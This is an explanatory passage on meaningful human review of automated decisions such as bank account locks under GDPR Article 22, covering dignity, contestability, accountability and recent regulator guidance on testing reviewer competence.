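Laws can require human involvement for reasons other than accuracy, such as dignity. The legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with protecting people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. On this view, the bank owes its locked-out customer a hearing even if the software makes fewer mistakes than staff do.

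Dignity is a good reason for a human to consider a person's case, but a weak defence of a ten-second approval, which gives that person neither a hearing nor a more accurate decision. A reviewer who returns accounts to thieves also harms the victims, whose interests matter too. Dignity is hardly relevant to deciding whether to isolate a server.

Another reason is that people should be able to contest decisions that harm them, and to do so they need to know why those decisions were made. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit that claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. Fraud teams legitimately worry that an explanation precise enough for an honest customer may also show a thief which behaviour to avoid.

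A second AI could review some appeals, and might correct more errors than a tired employee would. If an appeal is only meant to fix mistakes, the more accurate reviewer should handle it. But if the customer is entitled to an answer from someone responsible for the decision, software cannot provide that, however accurate it is.

Human involvement can also support accountability, provided the reviewers can get the system changed. A reviewer who can only confirm or release a lock has little to be accountable for. If 50 travellers complain about account locks caused by the same rule, someone should be able to correct the rule instead of just reopening each account.

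### Making the review effective

Recent guidance focuses on the conditions under which people review decisions. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on meaningful human intervention, warning that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect a reviewer's judgement. Later that year the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, said in a paper that many common assumptions about human oversight are too optimistic.

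On 31 March 2026, Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on the new British rules, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's technology and innovation office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, recommends that review be timely, meaningful and competent, though it is not official guidance.

Timeliness is easy to check, but checking competence requires knowing how reviewers handle cases that the software got wrong. A bank could insert old cases with known outcomes into the queue, give some of them deliberately incorrect scores, and count how many errors its staff corrected and how many correct locks they undid. Microsoft's phishing trial used a similar method.

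The bank would also have to make sure the reviewers were doing the work themselves. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI contractors hired to grade AI answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.
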